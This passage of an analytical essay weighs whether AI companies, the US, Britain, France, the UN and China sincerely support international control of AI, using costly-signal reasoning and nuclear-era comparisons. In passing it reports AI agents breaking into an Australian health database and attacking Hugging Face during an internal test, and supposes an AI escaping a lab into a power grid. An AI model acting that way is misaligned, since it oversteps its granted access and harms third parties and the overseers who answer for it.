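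Perplexity is simple to calculate, but that isn't enough for a treaty. The result depends on the text, so inspectors would have to keep a test text that no company had trained on. Models that divide text into pieces of different lengths can't be compared without a correction. Later training can also make a model much better at practical tasks while barely improving its prediction of ordinary text, and may even worsen that prediction. A developer could then stay within the limit with a more dangerous model. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

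NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. This is a real disclosure, since rivals will learn how fast OpenAI is improving. But it is only modest evidence of sincerity, because a company that is ahead may enjoy advertising its lead, and nobody outside can yet confirm the numbers. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The detail to look for is a number at which OpenAI would stop, published before its models reach it.

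### What no company can offer

Even a sincere company cannot deliver international control, because only governments can give foreign inspectors the right to enter a building or punish a company that keeps them out. The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would use the time to catch up. The administration also influences who may use the best models, as with the export-control order against Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners.

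When Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting convened by France, they could make requests but could not offer anything on behalf of the United States, which can veto whatever the Council might decide. A company risks little by asking for something its own government has already refused. The appeals could still be sincere, but a sincere company would have had to make the same speech to the same audience, so the speech is little evidence either way.

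The dependence on Washington also affects the terms of the proposals. Lehane said in May that the United States could use its lead in AI to create a global mechanism in which China might take part, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In September OpenAI proposed building on a network of institutes in countries such as Britain, Japan and India, with CAISI as coordinator. It is natural to ask an American president for a body run from Washington, but Beijing has little reason to let such a body inspect it. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) notes that Chinese state media had already called Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown a disguised attempt to contain China.

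American leadership could therefore work as a joker, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it as one. The company's past language makes such an intention easier to suspect. In its 2025 submission for the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI described America as competing with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030". The innocent explanation is that OpenAI was addressing Washington both times and used arguments that Washington liked. A willingness to accept joint leadership, or a neutral host such as the United Nations, would be evidence of sincerity because it would please Beijing and irritate the White House.

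Governments can use the companies' offers without first deciding whether they are sincere. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, advise the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable. A company that wanted delay or praise would object to that condition, or agree to it and then negotiate it away.

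In 2023 OpenAI also suggested a step that needs no treaty: companies could voluntarily begin to do what an international agency might one day require. Part of this has happened. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let the US government review its models under a voluntary order. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 could also have restricted a model's deployment. A company could give outside evaluators that power by contract, for one model and a fixed number of months, without waiting for the Security Council.

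## What have governments offered on international control of AI?

The United States leads in AI in 2026, as it led in atomic energy in 1946, but this time it has not offered international control. Its officials have said publicly several times that they do not want it. Other countries therefore do not have to judge whether an American offer is sincere, as Soviet diplomats had to with the Baruch Plan. Calls for international rules come mainly from the UN Secretary-General and from countries such as Britain and France, which have much less to give up.

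### Washington's refusals

American policy used to be less firm. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* describes the first government talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki thanked him for American leadership, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. None of this put anything American under international control, but an optimist could have seen it as a start. After the presidency changed hands, the government began to refuse outright, which is a plain case of the type shift problem.

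Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has delivered most of the refusals. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account in The National Interest. He repeated the refusal in New Delhi the following February. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Kratsios quoted him at the Security Council the next day.

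Kratsios mainly argues that American representatives will make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, as he told the Council, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that in New Delhi he also argued against a world regulator, claiming that bureaucracy and centralised control would stop people from benefiting from AI. In September he added that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology that nobody fully understands yet, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

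The administration denies that it is leaving AI unsupervised. Kratsios says it has worked with the leading companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Trump's own reason is competition. He told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presents the lead as protection, blaming Chinese models for AI-based attacks and calling American laboratories the best defence against them, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

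The argument about who decides is the strongest of these. Voters can remove a Congress that regulates badly but not an international inspectorate, and a country that gave an inspectorate power over its companies might struggle to take it back. The argument is weaker when an accident crosses a border. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health database. Australia's parliament has no practical way to write safety rules for a laboratory in San Francisco. According to 444, OpenAI reported the break-in months later, in a message to a general email address.

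The other arguments support less than the administration wants. If nobody understands a technology well, that is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but also a reason to let more outsiders examine it. Bessent's claim about Chinese models is hard to reconcile with the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out.

The United States offers other countries the technology itself. In New Delhi, Kratsios told them that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic and invited them to use American systems for their own purposes. The United States made a similar choice after Atoms for Peace, when it favoured bilateral agreements over the IAEA.

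On 29 September, six days after Kratsios told the Council that American representatives would legislate, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence, the administration's preferred word for AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An outside auditor might share findings with other countries, but nothing obliges a company to allow that. The accord is mainly evidence of how lightly the administration wants to regulate at home, but a government that will not bind these companies by law is unlikely to let a foreign body do so.

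### What the UN, Britain and France would give up

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, though he noted that only member states could create one. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up something much weaker, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The following month Guterres asked governments to nominate experts and provide the resources the panel would need, according to a United Nations transcript. In the same speech he compared the task with nuclear arms control and aviation safety, UN News (2025) reports.

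The panel studies AI and has no inspectors. It published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, but it could not have entered OpenAI's offices to investigate. Accascina suggests a modest next step, in which the UN would assemble a small evaluation unit from resources it already has, such as its International Computing Center. AI companies would then extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and American governments to that unit. This would be a cheap way to find out whether the companies want international oversight, and member states could approve it without a treaty.

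Guterres would give up nothing under international control. The UN builds no frontier AI and would gain staff, money and influence from a new agency. He also has little power to carry out his proposal, so the test of acceptance hardly applies to him. But there is no good reason to think he is insincere. He warned about AI in his first address to the General Assembly and again in his farewell address in September 2026. His successor may care less about the issue.

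Britain has kept calling for international cooperation on AI through a change of governing party. In July 2023 it convened the Security Council's first discussion of AI, where the Conservative foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). At about the same time, the government announced that it had put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models, and that autumn it held the first global summit on AI safety. Three years later a Labour foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for international cooperation (The Star, *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026). By September her successor, Ed Miliband, was promising to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

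This consistency makes the type shift problem less worrying for Britain than for the United States. But the policy has been easy to keep. Holding summits brings a middle-sized country prestige, and politicians can gain too. The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* notes that Cooper's essay appeared while Labour figures were positioning themselves for a likely change of prime minister.

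The £100 million Britain spent on people who can examine AI models is better evidence of sincerity than its speeches. Any serious inspectorate would need such people, and a government that wanted only good publicity could have held a conference for far less. But Britain also had national reasons to want this expertise, so the spending is stronger evidence of concern about AI than of support for international control.

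Britain's domestic law does not yet match its diplomacy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, according to Accascina, the British testing institute still depended on voluntary agreements. Britain has something to put under international control, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A law giving foreign inspectors the right to enter those offices would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another summit, because Britain would risk annoying both Google and the US government.

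France also has an AI developer to protect, the Paris company Mistral. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement on AI and international security by four members of the Security Council, which France supported in December 2025. France later used its turn as president of the Council to call the meeting of September 2026. But in November 2023, when the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France had joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. Those rules would have applied to Mistral. This is a rare case in which France would have borne some of the controls itself, and it asked for weaker ones, though its policy may have changed since then.

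### Why a call can be cheap and sincere

Invented figures illustrate how unevenly the burden would fall. Suppose a strict international body would delay products and so cost the world's AI developers $100 billion a year, with American companies bearing 75% of this and British companies 2%. If a public call from either government raised the chance of creating the body by one percentage point, the call's expected cost would be $750 million a year for American companies and $20 million for British ones. Both countries would get about the same protection from an AI system that escaped human control.

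Calls like this demand so little of Britain and France that we can learn little about either government from them. They may still be sincere, since a government can want a rule that it would find easy to follow. By the test of acceptance, both governments would probably carry out most of what they propose.

The Americans can reasonably complain that Britain and France are asking them to give up more than they would themselves, as they could about Soviet calls to ban the bomb in 1946. To answer this complaint, Britain and France could offer to pay a large share of the costs of inspection, or to limit their own use of the most capable American models. Either offer would require a sacrifice from them, which would make their calls for international control better evidence of sincerity.

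### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common safety standards, and the governments then gave very different replies.

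The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged countries to make common rules within the UN, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Miliband said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and emergency response, and attacked what he called a quest for "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

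Kratsios accepted international dialogue but warned against letting it "drift towards global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice.

Russia's reply got less attention than the American one. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. Even if a future American president favoured an international inspectorate, Russia could veto it in the Security Council. Supporters would then need a separate treaty, as the founders of the IAEA did.

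### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American refusal applies to global bodies and leaves room for talks with China. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*), but they signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, American and Chinese officials held a first exchange while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

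On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Both governments published similar descriptions of the agreement. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American text gave no date for opening the channel. The text also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

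Such a channel would help if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese power grid, which could look like a deliberate American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was an accident. In November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

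Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary did promise more cooperation on AI. Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not describe them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). At the end of the month, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check it.

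In 2024 Biden and Xi made a similar promise that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but according to TAG24, little further cooperation had followed by May 2026. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but is vaguer. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. These plans are compatible with the understanding, because a drone can choose its own route after a person has ordered the operation, but they suggest that the Pentagon expects no tight limit on autonomy soon.

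American limits on chip sales are weaker evidence. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government can try to slow its rival and still sincerely want to hear about that rival's accidents. The harder the two compete, the more each may need a way to explain an accident.

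The incident channel is probably a sincere offer from both governments, judged by the test of acceptance. Each would give up almost nothing by using the channel, and each would benefit if the other did not mistake an accident for an attack. But the channel, like Eisenhower's uranium pool, requires so little that agreeing to it is almost no evidence of whether either government would accept international control.

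Domestic preparations would show whether the US and China seriously intend to use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. He said they would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. California already requires companies to report serious incidents, but a state agency cannot run a hotline to Beijing. A national reporting law, an office with a budget and the names of the officials on duty would all be better evidence than another summit statement. In mid-November, an investor quoted by The Straits Times was still asking how the text would define an incident and who would staff each end of the channel.

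The dialogue has moved a little, from a general promise in May to a specific channel in September, but much of what the leaders added in November was for show. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results might already be about as much as the relationship could bear. The two governments also disagree about where the talks are leading. A Chinese spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for global governance with the UN at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but the American government says it will never accept such governance.

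### Whether a refusal is more informative than a vague offer

An open refusal is usually stronger evidence of a government's intentions than a vague offer, because a government that wanted international control would have little reason to refuse it. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 30% chance that Washington would accept such control on reasonable terms. If 70% of willing governments and 50% of unwilling ones would make a vague offer, an offer should raise Beijing's estimate only to 38%. If 5% of willing governments and 40% of unwilling ones would refuse in public, a refusal should lower the estimate from 30% to 5%.

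The refusal also hurts the United States' image. Of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, 128 mentioned AI, and many of those expressed concern about control. China was able to look more cooperative than the United States. A government that cared only about public approval would have praised the idea of an international body and then let the negotiations drag on.

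Washington may make its smaller proposals more believable by being frank about what it rejects, much as in Yoder's model of bargaining over two issues. Chinese officials have less reason to suspect that the incident channel is a trick to get inspectors into their laboratories when Washington says it opposes global inspection.

Still, Beijing should not treat the refusal as permanent. A government may refuse in order to get better terms, and Trump mocked fears about AI in September but announced joint guardrails in November. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. The next president may also hold a different view.

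A government can take up even a propagandistic offer and help make it real, as the Soviet Union did with Atoms for Peace, but it cannot do this with a refusal. Washington has never proposed a global inspectorate, so China has no such offer to take up. China can, however, help make the incident channel real by asking for an opening date, a named office and a written list of the accidents that each side must report.

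## Is China offering shared control of AI?

China has not offered to put its own AI developers under international control. Since 2023 its government has published several plans for governing AI, and in July 2026 it brought together 28 other states to found an organization for AI governance. It mainly offers them training, technology and a voice in writing common rules. That offer can be entirely sincere without giving any foreigner the right to enter a Chinese laboratory.

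### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai organization

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It came closer than any other Chinese plan to proposing international control. It called for AI to always remain under human control, for testing based on a system's risk, and for United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI. It also condemned the use of technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back other countries, a day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

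China's next step was narrower, a resolution on capacity building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. Capacity building means helping countries get the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, including the United States. It did not require any country to limit anything, which helps explain the support.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an annual conference in Shanghai, where the organizers also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its safety proposals include shared testing methods and exchanges of information about threats, but it sets no limit on any developer. The Foreign Ministry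 official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A year later the emphasis had moved from guidelines to access. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists capacity building as WAICO's first priority, followed by matching AI suppliers with users and then supporting the UN. In November 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also said that WAICO focuses on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, according to the business outlet Yicai.

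### What the members agreed to

Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. SESEC counted 37 members in August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and Guo put the number at 38 in November. According to SESEC, most members have limited technological capabilities.

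Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO's four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and "non-discriminatory" environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address risks together. It may run a platform that matches supply with demand, and may help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. The agreement covers only civilian AI.

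A Council of all the members makes the decisions. It needs two-thirds of them present and decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting. If all 38 signatories ratified and only the minimum of 26 came to a meeting, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or anyone else.

Members will pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also consider their level of development. Companies and other governments can donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's work. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund WAICO, which drafts guidelines for AI developers.

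The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so China and Russia need at least one more state to ratify it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the broadcaster Vesti. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Magliveras worries that a body with three active members would be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two of them could hold a valid meeting.

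Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to inspect a laboratory, restrict a model or punish a member, and nothing that binds China's own developers. He thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules. China could in theory be outvoted on them, but it could then leave on a year's notice, and WAICO would have no inspectors to check whether anyone had obeyed.

### Access is a different offer from control

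WAICO resembles Atoms for Peace much more than the Baruch Plan. Eisenhower offered other countries help with reactors without asking the United States to stop making bombs. China is likewise offering help with AI without proposing to stop building more capable models.

Atoms for Peace eventually led to international inspection, and WAICO's supporters might hope that WAICO will too. But the IAEA mainly inspected countries that had received nuclear technology, while the suppliers kept their bomb plants closed to inspectors. If WAICO developed in the same way, it would check how banks in Cambodia used Chinese models long before it checked how Chinese companies built them.

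It would also have less leverage over the banks. A country with an imported reactor may need fuel for decades, and the supplier can ask for inspections in return. A bank that has downloaded an open model can run it for years without anyone's permission.

The offer of access looks sincere by the test of acceptance, because other governments accepted it and China then did its part by ratifying first. Guo called this evidence of a "sincere" will. Ratification shows that Beijing wants WAICO to exist. But the Standing Committee does not reject treaties that the leadership supports, and this one requires very little of China, so ratifying it is no evidence of how Beijing would respond to a treaty with inspectors.

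### What Beijing might want

Many Western analysts think China wants influence. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that WAICO can succeed without replacing existing institutions. He says it can make Chinese practice seem normal by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together, and that its members can then promote that practice in more powerful forums. He is especially worried that members will copy China's state control of information.

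The economist Alicia García Herrero describes the commercial side in the same collection. American laboratories charge high prices for closed models, while Chinese ones publish open models that are cheaper and nearly as good. If developing countries build on the Chinese models, American companies lose customers and pricing power. Wide adoption would also make it harder for Washington to isolate Chinese AI through export controls. Beijing can also cite WAICO's commitment to a non-discriminatory environment when arguing against those controls, and that commitment could make it awkward for the United States to join while keeping them.

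This account tends to neglect the joining governments' own reasons. According to a summary by Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Iranian officials similarly asked for affordable access at a Beijing meeting that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, notes that abrupt changes in American policy on foreign access to Anthropic's models may make China look like the steadier supplier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. A country without its own AI developers could reasonably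 agree with him and join, whatever China hoped to gain.

Some Chinese officials and scientists also seem to be afraid of AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that it brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint recommendations. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes how the Shanghai conference, with strong political backing, became a hub for workshops and policy dialogues, some on safety.

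Of these motives, only this concern gives Beijing a reason to accept control of its own developers. A government looking for customers would rather avoid inspections that delay its products, and countries that want access would not want it to withhold a model. But fear of AI does not by itself lead to international control, because Chinese officials who worry about accidents may decide it is safest to supervise Chinese companies themselves and keep foreigners out.

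### Would a government that only wanted influence do the same?

China already has binding rules for AI companies. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public are responsible for the content it produces. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. These rules show that the government can make its developers obey, which is an advantage over governments that rely on voluntary promises. But the Communist Party would want to control what chatbots say about politics even if it had no interest in international control. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, and the measures would not have covered a similar test in China. A rule for unreleased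 models would be better evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously.

China's safety institutions are harder to judge. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. It gives foreign researchers a contact, and some of its members do serious technical work. But a government seeking only prestige would also want such a counterpart, because other countries would otherwise hold their safety meetings without China. The association would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it published test results that embarrassed a leading Chinese company. Such results may exist, since Blablová cites studies in which prompts designed to defeat safeguards worked more easily on some leading Chinese models than on Western ones.

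Open models are good evidence that the offer of access is real. Once users have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, so they do not have to trust a promise of continued access to that version. Openness also costs the companies revenue, because they struggle to charge much for something anyone can run. García Herrero thinks this may leave them too weak financially to keep competing. However, openness gives the government exactly the benefits that a state seeking influence would want.

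The same releases are mild evidence against a willingness to accept control, since inspectors could not recall the models either. Chinese officials would answer that openness is a safety measure. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in Paris in February 2025 that open models let more people find and fix problems. Yoshua Bengio replied that they also let criminals misuse the technology. Fu's argument is persuasive for ordinary flaws but weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. If Beijing ordered a company to withhold the weights of a popular model because the model had failed a safety test, Beijing would be giving up influence for safety, which a government that wanted only influence would not do.

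Xi's promises of July 2026 are modest but easy to check. Caixin Global lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Divided equally among the 37 other signatories, the training places would come to about 27 per country each year. Other countries can count the trainees and visit the centres. They should also check how much of this is new, because Blablová suspects that WAICO may mostly bring together projects China already runs with individual countries. Powerful countries have long paid to train foreign officials, so even if China delivers everything it promised, that will be evidence only of shared access to AI, not shared control.

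China's willingness to work inside the UN is also weak evidence of sincerity. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, where China often does well, so a government seeking influence would praise the UN too. Caster observes that Beijing prefers UN processes run by governments to those that include companies and civil society. China also chose to set up WAICO outside the UN system, headquartered in Shanghai, although WAICO's agreement includes cooperation with the UN. China could provide stronger evidence by inviting the UN's scientific panel to examine one of the country's most capable models before release.

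The most important question is how anyone outside China would verify that its developers were keeping to an agreement. In the 2023 initiative, the government asked for AI that people could review, monitor and trace, but did not offer to let foreigners do the reviewing. The scientists' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued by IDAIS, is more specific. It recommends warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and asks developers of systems above them for a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design is safe. It also supports research into how countries could verify each other's claims. If Beijing adopted these ideas as policy and named a laboratory where foreigners could try them out, it would be taking a risk that would be hard to justify if it only wanted influence.

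The existing evidence should change an observer's estimate of Beijing's sincerity only slightly. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Beijing would open its laboratories to inspection if Washington did the same. If 90% of willing governments and 85% of unwilling ones would found a body like WAICO, its creation raises the estimate only to 21%. If 40% of willing governments and 5% of unwilling ones would let foreign evaluators test one unreleased model, such a test would raise the estimate from 20% to 67%.

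### Why a country that is behind may like limits

American companies still make the most capable AI models. That alone changes how to read a Chinese proposal, because the same rule can affect the leading country and the one behind it very differently. In a simple example, China is nine months behind the United States and both advance at the same speed.

| Rule | American companies stop | Chinese companies stop | American lead once both have stopped |
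|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freezes where they are | Today | Today | Nine months |
| Ceiling at today's best American level | Today | In nine months | None |
| Ceiling at a level the Americans will reach in a year | In 12 months | In 21 months | None |

A ceiling sets the same limit for both countries but lets the one behind catch up. A Chinese proposal for a ceiling would therefore be little evidence of sincerity, because even a government that cared nothing about safety would gain from one. A freeze preserves the American lead, so a Chinese offer to freeze would be much stronger evidence. An American offer would be stronger evidence if it proposed a ceiling rather than a freeze. For the same reason, the superpowers tended to propose bans when they were behind and freezes when they were ahead.

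The country that is behind may also gain from negotiations that never succeed, if the leader slows down during them. The idea that China is doing this does not fit its behaviour very well. A government that mainly wanted to buy time should have welcomed Dario Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, but Chinese state media attacked it as disguised containment. They may have feared that a slowdown would turn into a freeze.

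Inspection can also hurt the country that is behind. Inspectors counting the chips in Chinese data centres might find hardware that companies had obtained despite American export controls, or discover that China had less computing power than its rivals believed. Khrushchev kept inspectors out partly to hide Soviet weakness, and Beijing could have the same reason to refuse them.

A country that wants limits because it fears losing the race has a selfish reason to keep them, but that reason may disappear once it catches up. This is the power shift problem again, but here the weaker party's promise may not last.

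China's own nuclear history supports both halves of this argument. China denounced the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, then exploded its first bomb in October 1964. On the same day, it proposed a world summit on abolishing nuclear weapons and promised never to use them first. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, it gave up almost nothing by proposing abolition. Yet it never withdrew the promise and kept its arsenal small for decades, so at least part of the restraint was real. The arsenal began to grow quickly in the 2020s, when China was far richer.

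### How far the comparison with Moscow goes

Beijing's position resembles Moscow's in 1946 in some ways. Both governments were behind the United States in the technology, and both wanted each state to enforce the rules on its own territory. Gromyko's plan left punishment to national law, and Chinese officials insist on national sovereignty over AI. Both governments also had a large foreign audience that disliked American dominance.

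But Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm first. China has not asked American companies to delete their best models, and WAICO requires nothing of the United States unless it joins. The clause about discrimination irritates Washington, but WAICO can operate without American agreement, so China can get what it wants without an American refusal.

China also has much more to put under control than the Soviet Union did in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, whereas people all over the world use models made by Chinese companies, so a promise to limit those models would be a real sacrifice. China also has a reason to want common safety rules that the Soviet Union did not have, even if the United States never threatened it. Unlike a bomb, an AI system could escape from a laboratory by itself, and one that escaped in Shanghai could do its first damage in China.

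The largest difference is that the United States has now refused global control instead of proposing it, so China could propose a strict inspectorate with little risk that anyone would create it. A government that wanted only to embarrass Washington would have had good reason to do so. China has offered something smaller that it can deliver. It may fear that a future American president would accept inspection, or it may object to foreign inspectors so strongly that it won't propose them even for show. Either way, the lack of such a proposal is evidence that Beijing does not want its laboratories inspected and that WAICO is more than a stunt.

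WAICO's members could learn more about whether China's offer is sincere without waiting for Washington. Brazil or Kenya could ask the Council to require safety tests, with published results, for any model that a member supplies through the matching platform. The rule would mostly affect Chinese companies, since they would probably be the main suppliers. It would be much weaker than an inspectorate, but Beijing would have to choose between sparing its developers the tests and agreeing to a request from the countries it says WAICO is meant to serve.

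## What could an AI leader do that would be hard to fake?

The United States and its AI companies could take several steps that would show other governments their intentions more clearly than another summit speech. Some need only a contract or an act of Congress, while others depend on technology that nobody has built. CSET has applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, sink costs by building large testing facilities, or incur installment costs by keeping accounts of the chips in its data centres. CSET counts investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, because a developer can recover the expense later. That also makes it a weak signal of restraint, since a country bent on dominance would also want models it understood.

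### Evaluators who can publish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. An insincere company could safely agree to such a test because it could block a damaging report.

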